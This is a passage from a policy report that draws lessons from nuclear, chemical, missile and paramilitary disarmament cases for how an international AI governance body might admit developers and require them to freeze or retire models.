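Some of the secrecy can reasonably be defended, because bomb drawings are dangerous in anyone's hands, and the inspectors themselves recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining ones. But South Africa could have protected its designs and still had witnesses by admitting inspectors from countries that already knew how to build a bomb. The IAEA used nuclear weapons experts from such countries in 1993. The inspectors counted a component as destroyed only if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing and building a new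 one. An AI body could use the same standard and treat a model as retired once recovering it would take its owner at least as long as training a replacement.

### Why South Africa disarmed

South Africa chose to stop making weapons about 20 months before it joined the treaty, so the entry condition did not force a reluctant government to disarm. In Stumpf's account, the threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region had eased, which made the weapons unnecessary and possibly a liability. Membership offered better relations with other countries, especially in Africa, and political reform at home meant South Africa could expect to get them. Stumpf had an interest in presenting the decision as sensible, but the order of events supports his account.

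Pressure had achieved much less while the government still felt threatened. In 1976 the United States withheld fuel for a South African research reactor, and in 1978 it passed a law against transferring nuclear technology to countries outside the treaty. South African leaders concluded that these measures were really about their racial policies and that joining the treaty would bring no benefit until those policies changed. They completed their first usable device in 1979.

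The case is therefore better evidence that entry conditions screen applicants than that they change minds. The treaty admitted a country that had already decided to comply. It also gave that country a reason to dismantle every device, because it could not otherwise join honestly as a state without nuclear weapons. A company that had already concluded that its model was too dangerous to keep might respond to a retire-first rule in the same way, but one that still considered its model essential probably would not.

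### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime comes closest to a club whose members asked newcomers to give up something that they kept themselves.

[Editor's note: no source pages were supplied for the missile regime or Libya, so the rest of this section is from general knowledge and needs checking before publication.]

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as an informal understanding among exporters, not a treaty. Members restrict sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, but they may keep their own. They admit newcomers by consensus, so any member can set a condition for entry. In 1993 the United States asked new members other than the recognised nuclear powers to give up offensive missiles of that class.

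| Country | Joined | What happened to its missiles | What it stood to gain | Had it already decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | Scrapped the Condor II, a missile under development | Closer ties with the United States | Largely, though the air force resisted |
| South Africa | 1995 | Gave up its long-range missile and space rocket programme | Relief from US sanctions and better access to technology | Partly, since the military need had faded |
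| Ukraine | 1998 | Kept its Scud missiles | Nuclear and space cooperation with the United States | No |
| South Korea | 2001 | Accepted a 300-kilometre limit, which the United States agreed to raise to 800 in 2012 | A longer range than the 180 kilometres it had previously accepted | No |
| India | 2016 | Kept its long-range missiles | Easier access to technology, and recognition | No |

The Missile Technology Control Regime has no inspectors, so checking depended on arrangements between governments. Argentina sent parts of its Condor missile abroad for destruction, which gave outsiders physical evidence to examine. When the United States exempted a country from disarming, there was nothing to check.

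The countries that gave up the most had weak reasons to keep their missiles. Ukraine, South Korea and India valued theirs more, and the United States wanted something else from each of them. Ukraine, for example, agreed in 1998 not to supply turbines for an Iranian nuclear reactor. The exemptions also came later, so changing American priorities may explain them as well as the entrants' bargaining power does. Either way, the condition applied only while the United States insisted on it.

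An AI body that admitted members by consensus could develop the same kind of unwritten rule. One founder could demand that a weak applicant delete its model but exempt a useful ally. Applicants that expected an exemption would have a reason to hold out for one.

### Libya and North Korea's argument

Libya had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975, so its secret nuclear programme violated the treaty. In 2003 it wanted to end its isolation. After months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced in December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

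Foreign teams were present for much of Libya's disarmament. In early 2004 the United States flew nuclear equipment and documents out of the country, while the IAEA checked what Libya had built and bought. Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and began destroying its stocks under inspection. The checks were good but missed some weapons. After the government fell in 2011, its successors declared chemical weapons that it had hidden.

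The United States delivered the inducements, lifting most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya had been trying to end its isolation since the 1990s, so the offer probably strengthened an existing inclination. How much the 2003 invasion of Iraq contributed to Libya's decision remains disputed.

In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and NATO countries bombed them. That March, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. North Korea repeated the argument in 2016, after a nuclear test, and in 2018, when an American official proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament.

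The usual reply is that Libya had no deterrent to give up. It had bought centrifuges and a bomb design, but had not made the material for a bomb and was years from having one. It still held some chemical weapons in 2011, but they did not prevent the intervention. North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, before the intervention, so Libya's fate cannot explain why North Korea built them.

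That reply weakens the comparison but does not refute it. Libya gave up the chance of having a bomb by 2011, though nobody can know whether it would have succeeded. The agreement also did not protect Gaddafi from an intervention on other grounds. The different cause of the later attack matters little to a government deciding whether to disarm.

AI companies could face a milder version of the same problem, though without the threat of bombing. A developer that retired its best model to join could later lose the benefits of membership in an unrelated dispute, and would then have less to bargain with. Companies would face less risk if the benefits continued for years and a court could enforce them. Governments would instead have to rely on keeping something they could still withhold.

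## Arms control bodies that admitted armed states first

South Africa was unusual in disarming before it joined. Most armed states that have entered an arms control body still had their weapons when they joined. The bodies then required anything from almost nothing to the complete destruction of those weapons within ten years.

### Members that kept their weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, after the far more ambitious plans of 1946 had failed. Three of its founders, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, already had nuclear weapons, and its statute let them keep making more. An applicant must be "able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership", and those obligations don't include disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are also members. The statute reserves seats on the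 governing board for the members most advanced in atomic technology, much as the draft superintelligence treaty does for the leading AI powers.

Admitting armed states without requiring them to disarm first gave the International Atomic Energy Agency time to gain experience with inspections. In 1959 it agreed to monitor uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in 1961 it adopted its first general rules for inspection. When diplomats finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, they could assign the checking to an organisation that already had inspectors. The armed founders gave up little under this arrangement, and their arsenals grew several times over in the meantime.

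The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits nuclear-weapon status to the five countries that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. France and China were among the five but did not join until 1992, so letting a state keep its weapons does not guarantee that it will join.

In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members promise "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or target and provides for no inspectors. The world had roughly 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and roughly 70,000 at the peak in 1986. By January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241, according to estimates by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail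 after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of this drop of more than 80 percent from the peak followed deals between Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War. Article VI may have encouraged those deals, but the two governments also had strong reasons of their own, including cost and the fear of war.

Members without nuclear weapons once had some leverage over the five. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, as Finke notes, so they could have refused to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent in return for promises that included a complete ban on nuclear tests, which has still not taken effect. Since then they have mostly had to press their case at review conferences held about every five years, and the last three ended without agreement.

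The latest NPT review conference failed on 22 May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that negotiators had dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear sites. Iran's complaint points to a weakness of letting armed states join and keep their weapons. Members that gave up the weapon, or promised never to build it, depend on the restraint of members that kept it.

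Observers disagree about how much the failure had to do with disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The drafting history partly supports Chatham House's view. Geo News reports that negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February. Even with a deal on Iran, the final text would have contained few demands on the United States and Russia, which hold 90 percent of the warheads.

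An AI body that let its founders keep their models in return for a similar promise would probably face similar trouble, because members readily agree to a vague duty to negotiate later, but it is hard to enforce.

### A freeze while the talks went on

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. This was close to a freeze-first rule, except that the freeze began at about the same time as their talks on a test ban. No treaty required the freeze, and no inspectors monitored it.

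In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year from 31 October, when the talks would open, if the Soviet Union also stopped. The offer set off a rush of testing, and the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before that date. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 116 tests that year, about twice as many as in 1957, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. An AI body that announced a freeze several months ahead would give developers the same reason to bring forward their largest training runs.

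The talks then stalled over inspection. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Western governments wanted to visit about 20 suspicious sites a year. The Soviet Union offered three, because it suspected the visitors would be spies. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had no part in the talks, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the three negotiating powers still did not resume testing.

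The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, days after announcing it would. By early November it had set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever. It must have spent months preparing them while its diplomats were still in Geneva. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. President Kennedy said the following March that he would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium".

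The moratorium had some value. It held for 34 months between bitter rivals, a long time by the standards of AI development. It held because each side could detect a large test from far away and respond with tests of its own, which are the conditions bargaining theory gives for a conditional pledge. But neither side could see the other preparing to test again. A developer that had promised only to stop training could similarly spend the freeze building data centres and planning its next model.

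In July 1963 the three powers agreed on a narrower ban in less than two weeks. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect without visiting each other's territory, and it left out underground tests. Limiting the ban to tests that outsiders could detect made it easy to agree on and keep, but it also left weapons designers free to continue testing underground. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but the three powers went on to carry out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before the treaty.

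### India's exemption

India has received some of the benefits of membership in return for a limited freeze. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. From 1992, its rules barred most nuclear sales to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, except the five recognised nuclear powers. India tested again in 1998, but the group exempted it from this rule in September 2008.

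India repeated a promise it had made in 1998 not to test again. It also agreed to separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones and to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, operating or under construction, to permanent inspection by 2014. India chose which 14, and the other eight stayed closed to inspectors, along with its weapons plants.

The exemption brought inspectors into reactors that would probably have stayed closed to them, and India has not tested since. But India had already gone ten years without a test, so the promise required little of it. The freeze on testing also did not limit India's arsenal, which by SIPRI's estimates grew from 60–70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. Critics had warned that importing uranium for civil reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, but those totals can't show whether imports contributed to the growth.

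The suppliers had less to offer India afterwards because it could already buy reactors and fuel. India applied for full membership in 2016, but China has insisted that it first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has asked for the same treatment as India. A government could make a similar deal over AI, opening its commercial data centres to inspectors in return for advanced chips while keeping its military ones closed. The value of such a deal would depend on how easily work could be moved between the two kinds of data centre.

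### Chemical weapons and the ten-year deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, is the fullest test of a rule that lets states join first and retire their weapons later. Each member promises "to destroy chemical weapons it owns or possesses" and must declare what it has and where within 30 days of joining. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, check the declaration against the stockpiles, monitor the stockpiles and watch the weapons being destroyed.

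For the most dangerous category of weapon, the original members had to meet four targets.

| Years after the convention took effect | Date | Minimum share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2000 | 1% |
| 5 | April 2002 | 20% |
| 7 | April 2004 | 45% |
| 10 | April 2007 | 100% |

The targets started low because members first had to build special plants. Members could also grant an extension of up to five years, to April 2012, the latest date the convention allowed.

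Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, missed even the 1 percent target and finished in September 2017. The United States, with about 28,000 tonnes, finished in July 2023, eleven years after the last permitted date. Both had underestimated the cost, and Americans living near the stores had fought plans to burn the chemicals. In 2011 the other members let the work continue and asked for more detailed reports, though they could have treated the two as violators.

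That was a reasonable choice, and inspection made it possible. Everyone could see that the declared weapons were in known stores and that the total was falling. By July 2023 eight countries had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. An AI body could also tolerate a developer missing its deadline for deleting a model, provided inspectors could confirm in the meantime that nobody was using or copying it. Without that confirmation, the body could hardly tell a delay from a decision to keep the model.

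### Syria's incomplete declaration

This approach depended on honest declarations. Syria joined the OPCW in September 2013 to ward off airstrikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria was in a civil war, and a rule requiring it to disarm before joining would have left its stockpile in place until someone destroyed it without inspectors. As a member, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Foreign ships took the most dangerous chemicals away in 2014 for destruction abroad. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

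But Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden part of the programme. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems reported with Syria's declaration since 2014, of which inspectors had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 could involve large quantities of undeclared chemicals and munitions. Syria declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

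Membership did not stop the attacks either. OPCW investigators concluded that government forces used sarin and chlorine during the war, including in 2017, more than three years after Syria had joined. Assad's government denied it. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had imposed this penalty on any member, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The suspension did not make Assad's government correct its declaration.

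After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, Syria's new authorities invited inspectors to places they had never been able to visit. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) gives Syria's count as 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. In June the new government added a production facility, two storage sites and a nerve-agent ingredient to the old declaration, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

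In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that all 42 were empty, so destroying them removed much less danger than destroying filled bombs would have. The search is also far from over. The OPCW's May report mentions 75 undeclared cylinders that had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in early November another team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

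Russia, Assad's old ally, instead blames the OPCW for the long delay. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the case for more than a decade and hunting for "so-called concealed elements" in order to blame the former government. Inspectors had found such elements four months before he made the accusation in September 2026.

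In 2021 the OPCW's members decided to restore Syria's voting and other rights only after it completed a list of steps, including settling every open question about its declaration. In November 2025 they allowed their executive council to take partial progress into account. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that Syria had completed none of the steps, but the council restored its vote in July. This seems sensible, given the new and helpful government in Damascus. It also shows that a body's members can replace even a strict written condition when they prefer a different one, as happened with American conditions for joining the missile regime.

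Keeping Syria out until it disarmed would probably not have been better. Early admission led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a war zone, and a retire-first rule would have offered no obvious way to do that. It also gave inspectors years to record discrepancies. The OPCW holds that Syria's duties continue whoever governs it, so the new authorities inherited a legal obligation and a list of unresolved questions. The strongest counterargument is that joining relieved the pressure on Assad while he kept some of his weapons and used them.

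### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, along with shorter-range ones that Russia removed within months. Ukraine had the world's third-largest number of warheads on its soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994 as a state without nuclear weapons, although most of the long-range warheads were still there, and the last of them left in 1996. In practice, Ukraine joined first and gave up the warheads afterwards, although the treaty formally has no such option.

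In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send at least 200 warheads to Russia over ten months. In return, Russia would supply reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium over the same period. Either side could stop if the other did, and the exchange went ahead.

The other part came on the day Ukraine joined, when Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's "independence and sovereignty and the existing borders" and not to use force against it. The United States had deliberately offered "assurances" and not a guarantee of military help. The memorandum commits the signatories to consult each other if questions arise about these promises, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacks or threatens Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

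In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and declined to attend the consultations Ukraine requested. In February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money but did not fight.

This is a clear example of the commitment problem. Russia delivered the fuel while Ukraine could still withhold warheads, but broke its promise on borders twenty years later, after Ukraine had given them all up. The United States and Britain met the literal terms of what they had signed, but those terms required little of them.

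It is less clear that Ukraine should have refused to disarm. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it needed a nuclear deterrent against Russia, and many Ukrainians now agree. But Ukraine could not fire the missiles without replacing the control systems, its economy was collapsing, and both Russia and the West would have opposed it. The West might have withheld aid in the 1990s, or Russia might have attacked much earlier. An actor that cannot fully use the weapons it gives up has less bargaining power than their number suggests.

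The main lesson for an AI body is that a company or state retiring a capability in stages should be wary if anything promised in return is due after the final stage. Ukraine would have been worse off if its membership had been delayed until it had handed over every warhead, because it would have disarmed before receiving even the assurances.

### A treaty that offers both routes

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from having nuclear weapons. None of the governments that drafted it in 2017 had any, but Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state join either before or after destroying its weapons.

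| | Destroy, then join | Join, then destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining | Eliminate the whole nuclear weapons programme | Nothing |
| On joining | Help an international authority verify that the programme has gone | Take all weapons out of operational service at once, and submit a plan for destroying them within 60 days |
| Afterwards | Accept permanent inspection of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Destroy the weapons within ten years, under verification, then accept the same permanent inspection |

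The drafters left the deadline blank. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the members set it at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. Negotiators had also tightened the rules in 2017 for states that disarm before joining. An earlier draft only required inspectors to account for such a state's nuclear material. The final text requires someone to verify that the state has eliminated its weapons programme, a task that inspectors had to improvise in South Africa.

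That authority still exists mostly in the treaty's text. At their first review conference, members stressed the need to advance a way of verifying disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. When the conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, so members have had no urgent reason to finish working out how to verify disarmament.

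Supporters did not expect the nine nuclear-armed states to join soon. They wanted to stigmatize nuclear weapons, as earlier bans had done for landmines and cluster bombs, and on that view the treaty can do some good even without an armed member. But it has not yet brought any dangerous capabilities under inspection. None of the nine has joined, although the treaty lets them do so either before or after they disarm.

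### What early inspection can find out

Inspectors who arrive before the weapons have gone can check a declaration against real objects. The figure of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons is therefore much more reliable than anything inspectors could reconstruct from South Africa's handwritten lists. Finding what a member left out is harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Syria's declaration was badly incomplete, even though the chemicals it listed were real and inspectors watched their removal.

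Early access also helps inspectors check whether a declaration is complete, though less reliably. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors in to check its declaration in 1992. Within months, their samples suggested that it had made plutonium more often than it had declared, but the inspectors had no power to hold North Korea to the treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed that decision, and left in 2003, though Finke notes that many members do not recognise its departure.

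A developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors is in Syria's position. The inspectors can confirm that it destroyed the copies it showed them. They may also find a copy it did not mention by reading access logs and interviewing engineers while the records and staff are still there.

It is much harder to tell whether admitting armed states first makes them more likely to disarm. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have almost the same rule for armed states that join, giving them ten years to destroy their weapons and up to five more by agreement. Eight countries with declared chemical weapons have joined under that rule, including the two with the largest stocks, but no nuclear-armed state has. Since both treaties let states join before they disarm, that order cannot explain the difference.

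How much states valued their chemical weapons better explains whether they kept their promises. In 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Both had nuclear and conventional weapons that were more useful to them. The convention therefore gained its two most important armed members partly because they had already decided to disarm. Syria had made no such decision; it joined only under threat and then cheated. Syria is only one case, but it fits the idea that members with little use for a weapon keep their promises best.

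AI developers replace their models every few months, so they may find it easy to retire an old model once they have a better one. These treaties give little reason to think a developer would give up its newest model as readily.

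## Disarmament and entry into government in peace settlements

A rebel group that hands over its guns may have nothing left to protect it, unlike a government that destroys its chemical weapons but still has an army. The group usually gets a share in government in return, and negotiators must decide whether it disarms before entering government, afterwards or in stages. In Northern Ireland, the same parties tried several of these options between 1995 and 2007.

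The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought since about 1970 to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Its political ally, Sinn Féin, shared that aim and won votes mainly from Catholics. Most Protestants were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and loyalist armed groups killed people for the same cause. In 1994 the IRA and the main loyalist groups declared ceasefires, and Sinn Féin expected to join talks on the region's future.

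### A demand for some weapons first

In February 1995, senior British and Irish officials advised their governments to be flexible about disarmament. McCullagh, McMorrow and McCarthy, in *'Foolishly impaled'*, report from Irish state papers that the officials did not want either government to make it a precondition for political progress. On 7 March, however, Sir Patrick Mayhew, the British minister for Northern Ireland, gave a speech in Washington setting three disarmament conditions for Sinn Féin's entry into talks with the other parties. The IRA had to be willing in principle to disarm, agree on a method, and give up some arms in advance. McKittrick (1995), in *Washington 3*, identifies the demand for arms in advance as the main point of disagreement between the British and Irish governments.

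The British government gave a practical reason for this small retire-first rule. In May 1995 a minister told Parliament that others would not sit down with a party tied to a fully armed IRA (Hansard, 1995). The weapons themselves mattered less. According to a record in the National Archives of Ireland (1995), the Irish side told Mayhew that month that the security forces worried mainly about the IRA's ability to make new weapons, and he did not disagree. In November the head of the British army in Northern Ireland and Ronnie Flanagan, a future police chief, privately said much the same. Flanagan thought there was "never any hope" of getting even a few arms before talks.

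Meeting the demand to decommission weapons would not have made anyone much safer, but it would have been a great sacrifice for the IRA. The Irish Times' *Decommissioning is central to peace process* describes Belfast graffiti that equated giving up one bullet with surrender.

### Rules of conduct in place of disarmament

In November 1995 the two governments asked three outsiders for advice: the former US senator George Mitchell, the Canadian general John de Chastelain and the former Finnish prime minister Harri Holkeri. The British government told Parliament that it was not asking them to question the demand that armed groups give up weapons before talks (Hansard, 1995). They effectively questioned it in January 1996, when their report (International Body on Arms Decommissioning, 1996) concluded that the groups would not give up any weapons before talks. Even many people who wanted the groups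 to do so were convinced they wouldn't.

The report proposed that parties should instead make six commitments before entering the talks. People now call these the Mitchell principles:

- to settle political issues only by democratic and peaceful means
- to disarm all paramilitary organisations completely
- to let an independent commission verify that disarmament
- to renounce force and threats of force as a way to influence the talks, and to oppose their use by others
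- to abide by any agreement, and to seek changes to it only peacefully
- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and take steps to prevent them

An AI body could similarly admit a developer that still has a dangerous model but promises not to attack anyone with it, not to threaten its release during negotiations, and to let inspectors verify its eventual retirement. A developer can easily make these promises without intending to keep them, so they are a poor way to screen applicants, but breaking them would give the other members agreed grounds for expulsion.

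The three outsiders also suggested that the armed groups give up some weapons during the talks, in small mutual steps. Nobody would face prosecution for possessing the arms they handed over, and police could not examine those arms for evidence. An AI body that wanted developers to reveal undeclared copies of a model would need a similar amnesty, because a penalty for having kept a copy would give developers a reason to keep hiding it.

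On 9 February 1996, less than three weeks after the report, the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London that killed two people. *'Taking the gun out of Irish Politics'* (McInnes, 1997) describes a peace process in danger of total collapse by early 1997.

### Entry first, weapons later

Tony Blair's government, which took office in May 1997, stopped insisting that the IRA hand over weapons before Sinn Féin could join talks. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July, and in September Sinn Féin accepted the Mitchell principles and joined the talks. Within days the IRA said it had problems with parts of the principles and was not itself taking part in the talks. An AI body would have a similar gap in its rules if a company joined while its parent company or a military customer held a copy of the model and had made no commitments.

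The principles still had some force. In February 1998 the British and Irish governments excluded Sinn Féin from the talks for just over two weeks after police blamed the IRA for two killings. Sinn Féin then returned, and in April the parties reached the Belfast Agreement, under which unionists and nationalists would share a government. The parties promised to use their influence to bring about complete disarmament within two years, but the agreement set no penalty for missing that deadline.

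Unionists then revived the demand that disarmament come first, this time as a condition for sharing power. Their leader, David Trimble, called the policy "no guns, no government", and it delayed the new government for more than a year, as Keenan recalls in *Millstone around peace process has finally been removed*. Trimble relented in late 1999, after the IRA agreed to appoint someone to talk to the disarmament commission, which de Chastelain now led.

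| Date | Sinn Féin's position | What the IRA had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | Joins the talks | Renewed its ceasefire |
| December 1999 | Enters government with two ministers | Named a representative to the commission |
| February 2000 | Loses office when Britain suspends the government | Given up no weapons |
| May 2000 | Returns to office | Offered to open some arms dumps to inspectors |
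| October 2001 | Remains in office | Put its first weapons beyond use |
| October 2002 | Loses office again | Put a second batch beyond use |
| September 2005 | Still out of office | Put beyond use all the arms it admitted to having |
| May 2007 | Returns to office | Ended its armed campaign, while Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police |

Britain suspended the shared government four times in under three years, twice for a day. The first suspension came because the IRA had not begun to disarm. In a December 1999 report, reproduced by CAIN (1999), Ulster University's archive on the conflict, the commission had repeated its view that disarmament "cannot be imposed". The last suspension followed police allegations of republican spying in government offices and lasted until 2007.

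For a time the IRA allowed limited inspection of its weapons. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and the South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa visited some of its dumps three times between June 2000 and May 2001, according to CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD)*. They reported that nobody could use the weapons there without their noticing. The arrangement was enough to restart Northern Ireland's government, but it did not satisfy unionists for long. A developer could offer something comparable by placing a model's weights in sealed storage.

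The commission announced in September 2005 that the IRA had finished disarming. In CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), de Chastelain says that he and a colleague had handled every weapon. The quantities were consistent with the security forces' estimates, though those gave only broad ranges. The law barred the commission from recording serial numbers, and the IRA refused to allow photographs. De Chastelain believed the IRA's assurance that nothing was left, but admitted that he could not be certain.

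### Who paid for the delay

The main evidence offered that the precondition delayed peace is the collapse of the first ceasefire. The IRA's supporters told Mitchell's group that nobody had asked for prior disarmament before the ceasefire, and that there would have been no ceasefire if anyone had. Gerry Adams, Sinn Féin's leader, blamed the return to violence on Britain's refusal to start talks, and McCullagh and colleagues find that the Irish government at least partly agreed. Once Britain dropped the demand, Sinn Féin joined talks within months and the parties reached an agreement by the following spring.

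Mayhew answered that unionists might never have started negotiating if they had expected disarmament to come later. He was partly right. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the harder-line of the two main unionist parties, left the talks over Sinn Féin's entry. But Trimble's Ulster Unionist Party, then the larger, stayed even though no weapons had been handed over, and its participation was enough for an agreement.

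Trimble's party later lost support over that decision, which is the main evidence for the opposite reading. 4NI's *Support for Agreement at all-time low, survey shows* (2003) reports that in a February 2003 poll, only 36 percent of Protestants would still have voted for the Belfast Agreement, down from 53 percent in 1998. The Ulster Unionists had already lost four of their ten seats in the 2001 British election, while the DUP went from two to five, according to a paper in CAIN. Sinn Féin's vote rose from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 23.5 percent in 2003, by the count of ARK (2018), a Northern Irish research centre, although the IRA still had most of its weapons.

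Disarmament cannot explain all of this. The SDLP, a moderate nationalist party with no armed ally, also lost ground to Sinn Féin, so voters were leaving the centre on both sides. Many unionists disliked the early release of prisoners and police reform as well. Still, 60 percent of Protestants in the 2003 poll wanted the agreement to work.

Each reading is probably right about a different decision. Britain's demand that the IRA give up weapons before talks delayed the talks and produced no weapons. Letting Sinn Féin into office with an unenforceable deadline for disarmament then left Trimble with little to show his voters. Britain might have avoided both problems by opening the talks at once and tying each stage of power-sharing to a set amount of verified disarmament, though the IRA might have refused. Executives or ministers who agreed to admit a rival to an AI oversight body with its models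 intact could end up in Trimble's position, since their own shareholders or voters would blame them if the rival then stalled on freezing or retiring capabilities.

### Outside guarantees

Northern Ireland is one case, and an unusual one, because the British state never came close to collapse. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20 percent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Walter argues that states can keep their armies after making peace, while the two sides in a civil war must eventually merge or disband theirs. This creates an especially severe commitment problem, because a side that has disarmed can neither enforce the deal nor survive an attack.

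Walter counts 17 wars in which the two sides held formal talks. All six with an outside power as guarantor reached a settlement, compared with only two of the eleven without one. Including the 24 wars that never had formal talks would make the second figure two of 35, which exaggerates the difference.

Her method also somewhat favours her conclusion. She counted massive foreign ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, so success partly determined what counted as one. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees backed by force are necessary. El Salvador's rebels disarmed in 1992 with United Nations observers and police watching, but no foreign army to protect them.

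Walter's two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her theory. In both, the rival parties had no organised armies of their own to launch a surprise attack, so neither side had to go through a period of helplessness.

She doubts that disarming in stages solves the problem. However small the steps, at some point a group can no longer defend itself, and its enemy only has to wait for that point. Even a plan that is 95 percent safe may be unacceptable to people who could die if it fails. This limits how far the four-step exchange in bargaining theory applies, because there a developer that lost one step was only slightly worse off. Retiring capabilities in stages helps AI developers only if no single stage leaves one of them defenseless against another.

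Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement shows how negotiators can reduce that danger by giving each side protection that does not depend on the other's promises. Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of whom stayed with the rebels at their assembly points. Many of these points were near the border, so the rebels could escape if the government attacked. The white minority kept control of the air force, and its members could keep British citizenship. In Sudan in 1972, a much weaker guarantee from Ethiopia's emperor was enough because the settlement split the army command in the south equally between northerners and southerners.

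Walter argues that an outside power's guarantee is credible only if that power has its own reason to enforce the deal, enough force to punish either side, and a visible commitment such as troops on the ground. A government could meet these conditions for companies under its own laws, but no outside power could meet them for the United States and China, because none is strong enough to punish either country.

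### What must come before a risky step

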